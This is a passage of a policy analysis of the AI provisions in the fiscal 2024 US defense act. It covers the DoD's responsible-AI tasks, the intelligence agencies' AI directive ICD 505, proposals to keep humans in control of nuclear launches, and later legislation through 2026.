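The duty to stop using a faulty program applies only after repair has been "unsuccessful", and Congress set no time limit on repair attempts, so crews could rely on the program for months in the meantime. The ban lasts until effective repair is "achievable", a weaker condition than "achieved". Congress also did not specify who receives the report of a failure. The CDAO, whose job includes speeding up the adoption of AI, both chooses the framework and runs the process. An outside tester would have less reason to pass a weak system, but would probably also know less about it.

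### The deadline of 20 April 2024

Congress gave the secretary 120 days, until 20 April 2024, to complete everything in Sec. 1544, and 30 more days to brief the defense committees. This was tight but possible for some tasks, such as writing a timeline for agreeing on vocabulary or setting a schedule for reviewing the department's strategy.

The 120-day deadline was not realistic for the tasks that the DoD had to implement, such as putting language models on classified networks. The responsible-AI process had to reach across the whole department, including the combatant commands, and has to continue as the DoD acquires new tools. By comparison, Congress gave the department a full year for the vulnerability study, which was a single report. The DoD also spent 92 of the 120 days under temporary funding, which generally rules out new programs, because Biden did not sign the year's defense appropriation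 until 23 March 2024.

The section sets no penalty for missing the deadline, which is best understood as a way to bring officials before the committees by 20 May to explain their progress.

### What the department did

The DoD does not appear to have published an account of which of its documents correspond to which of the fourteen tasks. Its public actions overlap with several of the tasks, but some of those actions began before the act and others had different causes.

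On 10 August 2023, two weeks after the Senate passed its bill, Hicks set up Task Force Lima under the CDAO to assess and coordinate the department's use of generative AI. ChatGPT had been public for eight months, which was reason enough to create the task force, but she may also have been anticipating Congress, since the Senate bill already contained the forerunner of Sec. 1544.

In November 2023 the department released its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced the 2018 AI strategy. The act, signed seven weeks later, still named the 2018 document, but the first task was not out of date because it also covered "any successor strategy." The new strategy does not fulfill that task, since Congress wanted a procedure for reviewing strategies.

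The CDAO also published a Responsible AI Toolkit that month, with questions and tests for project teams. It could supply much of the framework that subsection (b) requires, but it does not force anyone to withdraw a failing system. The office seems to have been unsure how far to go. In GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, an official named Palmieri described looking for a balance between a core set of tools and "a set of criteria" that developers must meet before fielding AI, and Sec. 1544 favors the criteria.

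The workforce task was harder because the DoD had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce, as GAO reported in December 2023, days before Biden signed the act. Until the department decided which workers to count, it could not determine how many more specialists it needed.

Task Force Lima ended in December 2024. The CDAO and the Defense Innovation Unit replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which had about $100 million for pilot projects in areas such as planning, logistics and finance. The CDAO also issued a generative AI version of its toolkit. These steps are the closest public match to the generative AI plan that Congress ordered, but they came eight months after the deadline, and the cell was meant to get products to users rather than write policy.

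Commercial models reached classified networks at about the same time. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic and the software firm Palantir announced that they would offer Anthropic's Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies on systems accredited for secret data. Sec. 1544 was meant to produce this result, but the announcement does not show that the DoD ever wrote the plan. In mid-2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those ceilings do not necessarily conflict with the $75 million limit, which applies to the money the office commits in a year under one particular power, not to a contract's maximum value.

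The CDAO lost standing in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Until then it had reported to the department's top leadership. The move was unrelated to the 2023 act, but it created an awkward arrangement under Sec. 1521, because the CDAO now chairs a council on which the officer's boss is an ordinary member. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* lists Cameron Stanley as the current CDAO.

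GenAI.mil, which the department opened in December 2025, gave far more people access to generative AI. It started with a government version of Google's Gemini and was open to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. Its launch did not fulfill the order on commercial models, because that order concerned classified networks and GenAI.mil opened for unclassified work, including sensitive unclassified material.

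Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 also coincides with the act but does not result from it. It called for fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". The 30-day goal puts pressure on the responsible-AI process, because the CDAO would have to test each new model against the framework in a few weeks or let people use it untested.

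The second aim clashed with suppliers' rules. Anthropic sought assurances that the DoD would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the DoD designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October.

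### Later defense acts

Congress does not appear to have repealed or rewritten any of the four sections since 2023, though the evidence is better for some than for others. The govinfo edition of the Code includes provisions of the fiscal 2025 act and shows no changes by that act to the contracting power, the CDAO's control of data or Sec. 1544. The council and the duties over foreign network data are in other parts of the Code. For fiscal 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes no amendment to any of the four, but it covers only selected provisions.

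Congress instead added new orders on the same subjects. The fiscal 2025 act required the DoD to develop guidance on characterizing "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI programs, a task similar to the 2023 one on lethal planning. It also required the department to build its own general-purpose military AI systems and to avoid using its new computing capacity to duplicate products it could readily buy.

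The fiscal 2026 act, which President Donald Trump signed on 18 December 2025, overlaps even more. One section requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Another narrows the DoD's choice of commercial models by barring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, except under case-by-case waivers. Sec. 1533 of that act creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, covering test procedures and compliance with the DoD's ethical principles.

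That is very close to what subsection (b) had required by April 2024. If the CDAO had set up a working process by then, Congress would have had less reason to order another framework twenty months later. The new team may be meant to extend an existing process to newer models, but more likely the 2023 order had not produced a framework that the whole department used.

The fiscal 2027 bills could still change these sections. The House version dates from 13 May 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own version on 15 June.

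## Intelligence agencies and human control of weapons

The act also gave orders about AI to the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the other US intelligence agencies, because Congress included the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024 in it as Division G. This yearly law sets rules and authorizes funds for the intelligence agencies, much as an NDAA does for the military. It passes less reliably than the NDAA on its own, and Congress enacted none between December 2004 and October 2010. Attaching it to the defense bill avoids this problem. The two bills also overlap in subject, since half of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to the DoD. Congress combined them again a year later, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

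Three sections of Division G give AI tasks to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies. Sec. 7507, the least documented of the three, requires the director to oversee a program to advance microelectronics research in support of AI. Akin Gump noted that this duty, like the bug bounty, depended on available appropriations. It is unclear whether Congress funded the program.

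### Guidance for analysts

Sec. 7510 required only a briefing, due on 20 April 2024. The director had to determine whether the agencies' directives "furnish intelligence community analysts with sufficient guidance and direction" on AI tools, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*. The director then had to explain why they did or, if they did not, give Congress a plan and a timeline for updating them.

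The section names two directives, ICD 203 on analytic standards and ICD 206 on citing sources. An analyst might write a report from a language model's summary of forty intercepted messages. The analyst could cite the messages, the summary or the model, but if the report cited only the messages, a reader would not know that the emphasis came from software. Congress wanted to know whether the directives settled such cases.

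The briefing is not public. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list including changes made as late as March 2025, still dates both directives to January 2015. Either the director decided they were adequate or the agencies had not finished updating them. A new directive on AI has since answered part of the question.

### The intelligence agencies' AI directive

Sec. 7513 is the most demanding of the three sections. It amended a 2022 law that already required the director to set AI policies but gave no deadline and few details. The official text in GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now requires the director to establish policies on six subjects within a year of 22 December 2023. The director must also "annually review or revise each policy", so a review that changes nothing is enough.

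The main result was Intelligence Community Directive 505, which Director Avril Haines signed on 17 January 2025, 26 days late and three days before the Biden administration ended. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2025) cites the amended law as part of its authority, so its link to the act is much clearer than that of anything the DoD has published on the bug bounty or the 14 tasks. But the directive left several of the six subjects for later.

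| Policy due by 22 December 2024 | What ICD 505 did |
|---|---|
| A lexicon for AI and machine learning | Defined AI, but supplied no wider lexicon |
| Minimum guidelines for evaluating models, such as when to retrain or retire them | Required testing and periodic audits; let each agency choose how often to test |
| Tracking of other systems that a model's retraining or retirement affects | Required 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency |
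| Minimum documentation for outside suppliers' products | Ordered a central registry of models, but left the content of its entries open |
| Standards for documenting synthetic training data | Told the chief data officer to write them |
| Guidance on acquiring and modifying models that others have trained | Limited the data that agencies may use for training and fine-tuning |

Other documents may fill some of these gaps. *AI Ethics*, a page on the agencies' public website, lists interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, which fits the last row. The lexicon and the data standards may exist in documents the agencies have not released.

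Some of the rules that ICD 505 does set are strict. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. This covers much of what Congress asked about in Sec. 7510. If a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of all that data. Answers from a model fine-tuned on top secret reports would therefore be marked top secret even when the questions were harmless. Staff can apply a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it.

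The directive also has large exceptions. Most of it does not apply to free, unmodified AI that an agency uses on the same terms as the public. Agencies can waive the minimum risk-management practices, as long as they report each waiver to the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, normally within three days.

In August 2024, while his group was still drafting the directive, AI chief John Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) that it consisted largely of good governance practices, regardless of the political landscape. The directive survived the change of administration, with technical amendments to reflect President Trump's orders on diversity programs. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in April 2026, under a notice that all such policies were under review. The copy ODNI archived in July 2026 also lists it.

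ICD 505's section on risk is in more doubt. It takes its use restrictions and minimum risk practices from National Security Memorandum-25, which Biden issued in October 2024, and from a framework published with it. Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, after which the agencies were to update their own rules. It is not clear whether they have done so. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI had already been working on a new framework to speed up AI adoption.

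Trump could not rescind Sec. 7513 itself, and Congress has added to it. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* shows that December 2025 amendments kept the six subjects and added a requirement for testing standards proportionate to risk. They also extended the policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee's pending *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would revise the section again and provide for a review of how the agencies use AI to support targeting.

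### The 2023 nuclear launch bill

The main AI proposal that failed to get into the 2023 defense act concerned nuclear weapons. In April 2023, members of both chambers introduced a separate bill to stop AI from launching them, but it never became law. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the Senate version. The House sponsors included Democrats Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck.

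*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (Markey, Warren and colleagues, 2023) would have written an existing policy into law. It quoted the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a DoD statement of nuclear policy, which promised a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The bill would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control."

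The binding part of the bill was narrower than the 2022 policy. It used the definition of an autonomous weapons system in DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapons, which covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software that reads satellite data and warns the president of incoming missiles does not select or engage targets, so the definition excludes it, though it could influence the president's decision more than anything else. The 2022 policy covers such software because it "informs" the decision. The bill also banned spending on the use of such a weapon but not on building one.

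The bill's definition of meaningful human control also left unclear whether control had to continue after a weapon was activated. It required human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of the time, location and manner of use, but an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can select and engage targets without an operator. If control had to continue after activation, no weapon acting autonomously could meet the standard, and the bill would have banned them all for nuclear use. If choosing the targets beforehand was enough, some could meet it, but the bill needed to specify how much a person must decide in advance.

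### Lieu's amendments

Lieu then tried to put a simpler requirement into the NDAA. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) ordered the secretary of defense to ensure that "meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". It did not mention AI or autonomy. The first version, of 29 June, repeated the bill's definition, but Lieu removed it in a revision submitted on 10 July. In September he tried again with his *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023), a one-sentence funding ban for the yearly defense appropriations bill.

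| Proposal in 2023 | Legal form | Only for autonomous weapons? | Defines meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey bill, April | Ban on spending in any fiscal year | Yes | Yes |
| NDAA amendment, 29 June | Duty of the secretary of defense | No | Yes |
| NDAA amendment, 10 July | Duty of the secretary of defense | No | No |
| Appropriations amendment, 11 September | Ban on using that act's funds | No | No |

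Lieu may have dropped the definition to win votes. If the definition had applied to every nuclear weapon, it could have raised questions about ordinary missiles, which steer themselves after launch. But without it, the DoD would have decided what "meaningful" meant, and a hurried approval of a machine's recommendation might have counted as meaningful human control.

The NDAA amendment failed within days. The House passed its bill on 14 July, four days after the revision, and the bill's nuclear subtitle does not contain the requirement. The Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments that the House may debate, probably excluded this one, although the House could also have voted it down. House and Senate negotiators therefore had no such provision to remove from the House bill. The September attempt does not appear to have succeeded either.

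### Whether a law is needed

The argument for a law is that a president can change a policy without asking Congress. The framework published with Biden's memorandum barred agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 order withdrew the memorandum and its associated guidance, presumably including that ban, and does not mention nuclear weapons. One of the government's written commitments on the subject thus seems to have been dropped as a side effect of a general rewrite. This is not evidence that the administration wants to automate a launch, and the same order requires AI to be "controllable" and to respect the chain of command.

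Supporters could also argue that a law would help with diplomacy, because a foreign government has more reason to trust a promise that the next president cannot withdraw alone. The Markey bill quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, which had urged the United States to affirm its policy publicly and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Still, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024, without such a law, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

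Opponents can reply that a law would merely repeat existing policy and might hamper the command systems that detect an attack and carry the president's orders. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps fifteen minutes, so those systems need to sort data and pass messages quickly, and much of that work is automated. If lawyers had to decide whether each automated step reduced human control, useful upgrades could stall.

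These two objections partly conflict. A law that only repeated the policy would add no new limits on what the DoD may build, though it would make the existing limits harder to avoid. The worry about command systems is justified only if the law goes further than the policy or is too vague for engineers to apply.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. Three years after the bill, even the term "autonomous weapons" had no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Markey bill would have locked in the DoD's definition as of the day of enactment. This would have stopped the department from escaping the ban by rewriting its directive, but it would also have tied the law to a definition that might become outdated. A narrower law could avoid much of this trouble by applying its ban only to the decision to launch, without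 trying to define control in general.

### Notice of changes to the weapons directive

Congress enacted one modest check on autonomous weapons policy in 2023, Section 251 of the act, which began as Section 266 of the House bill. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), the secretary of defense must brief the defense committees within 30 days of modifying DoD Directive 3000.09 to describe the change and explain the reasons for it. Congress therefore learns of a change after the DoD has made it, and the section gives Congress no power to block it.

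In *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps*, Vincent (2023) reported that the directive had changed early that year for the first time since 2012, and that the DoD had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the directive's review process. Congress would not have learned whether any had from a briefing on changes to the directive's text. A year later, lawmakers addressed this gap by requiring an annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024).

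Sec. 251 became more important in June 2026, when the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. If the DoD met the 3 September deadline, it had to brief Congress by 3 October. There is no public sign of the update or the briefing.

### Nuclear weapons in later defense acts

Congress first put the principle of human control over nuclear weapons into a defense act in December 2024. The fiscal 2025 NDAA declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is weaker than what Markey and Lieu had proposed because it neither bans spending nor imposes a duty on the secretary of defense, but a president cannot repeal it by memorandum.

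The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its fiscal 2027 bill, which it finished marking up on 10 June 2026. The bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provision largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The idea had only a few sponsors in 2023, so its prospects have improved.

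The ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets, so under the committee's text software could draw up the list of targets as long as a person decided to fire. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a separate bill on 2 June that would have extended the ban to choosing targets, and the Markey bill had also covered target selection by autonomous weapons.

For other weapons, the committee tried to specify the meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Directive 3000.09 uses but does not clearly define. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work against an adversary who adapts, although the Arms Control Association noted that the department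 had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its own fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June. It is unclear whether that version contains a matching nuclear ban. If it does not, negotiators may decide whether to keep the provision. Congress does not appear to have finished the bill by early December 2026. A November summary of the defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, rather than as a public law.
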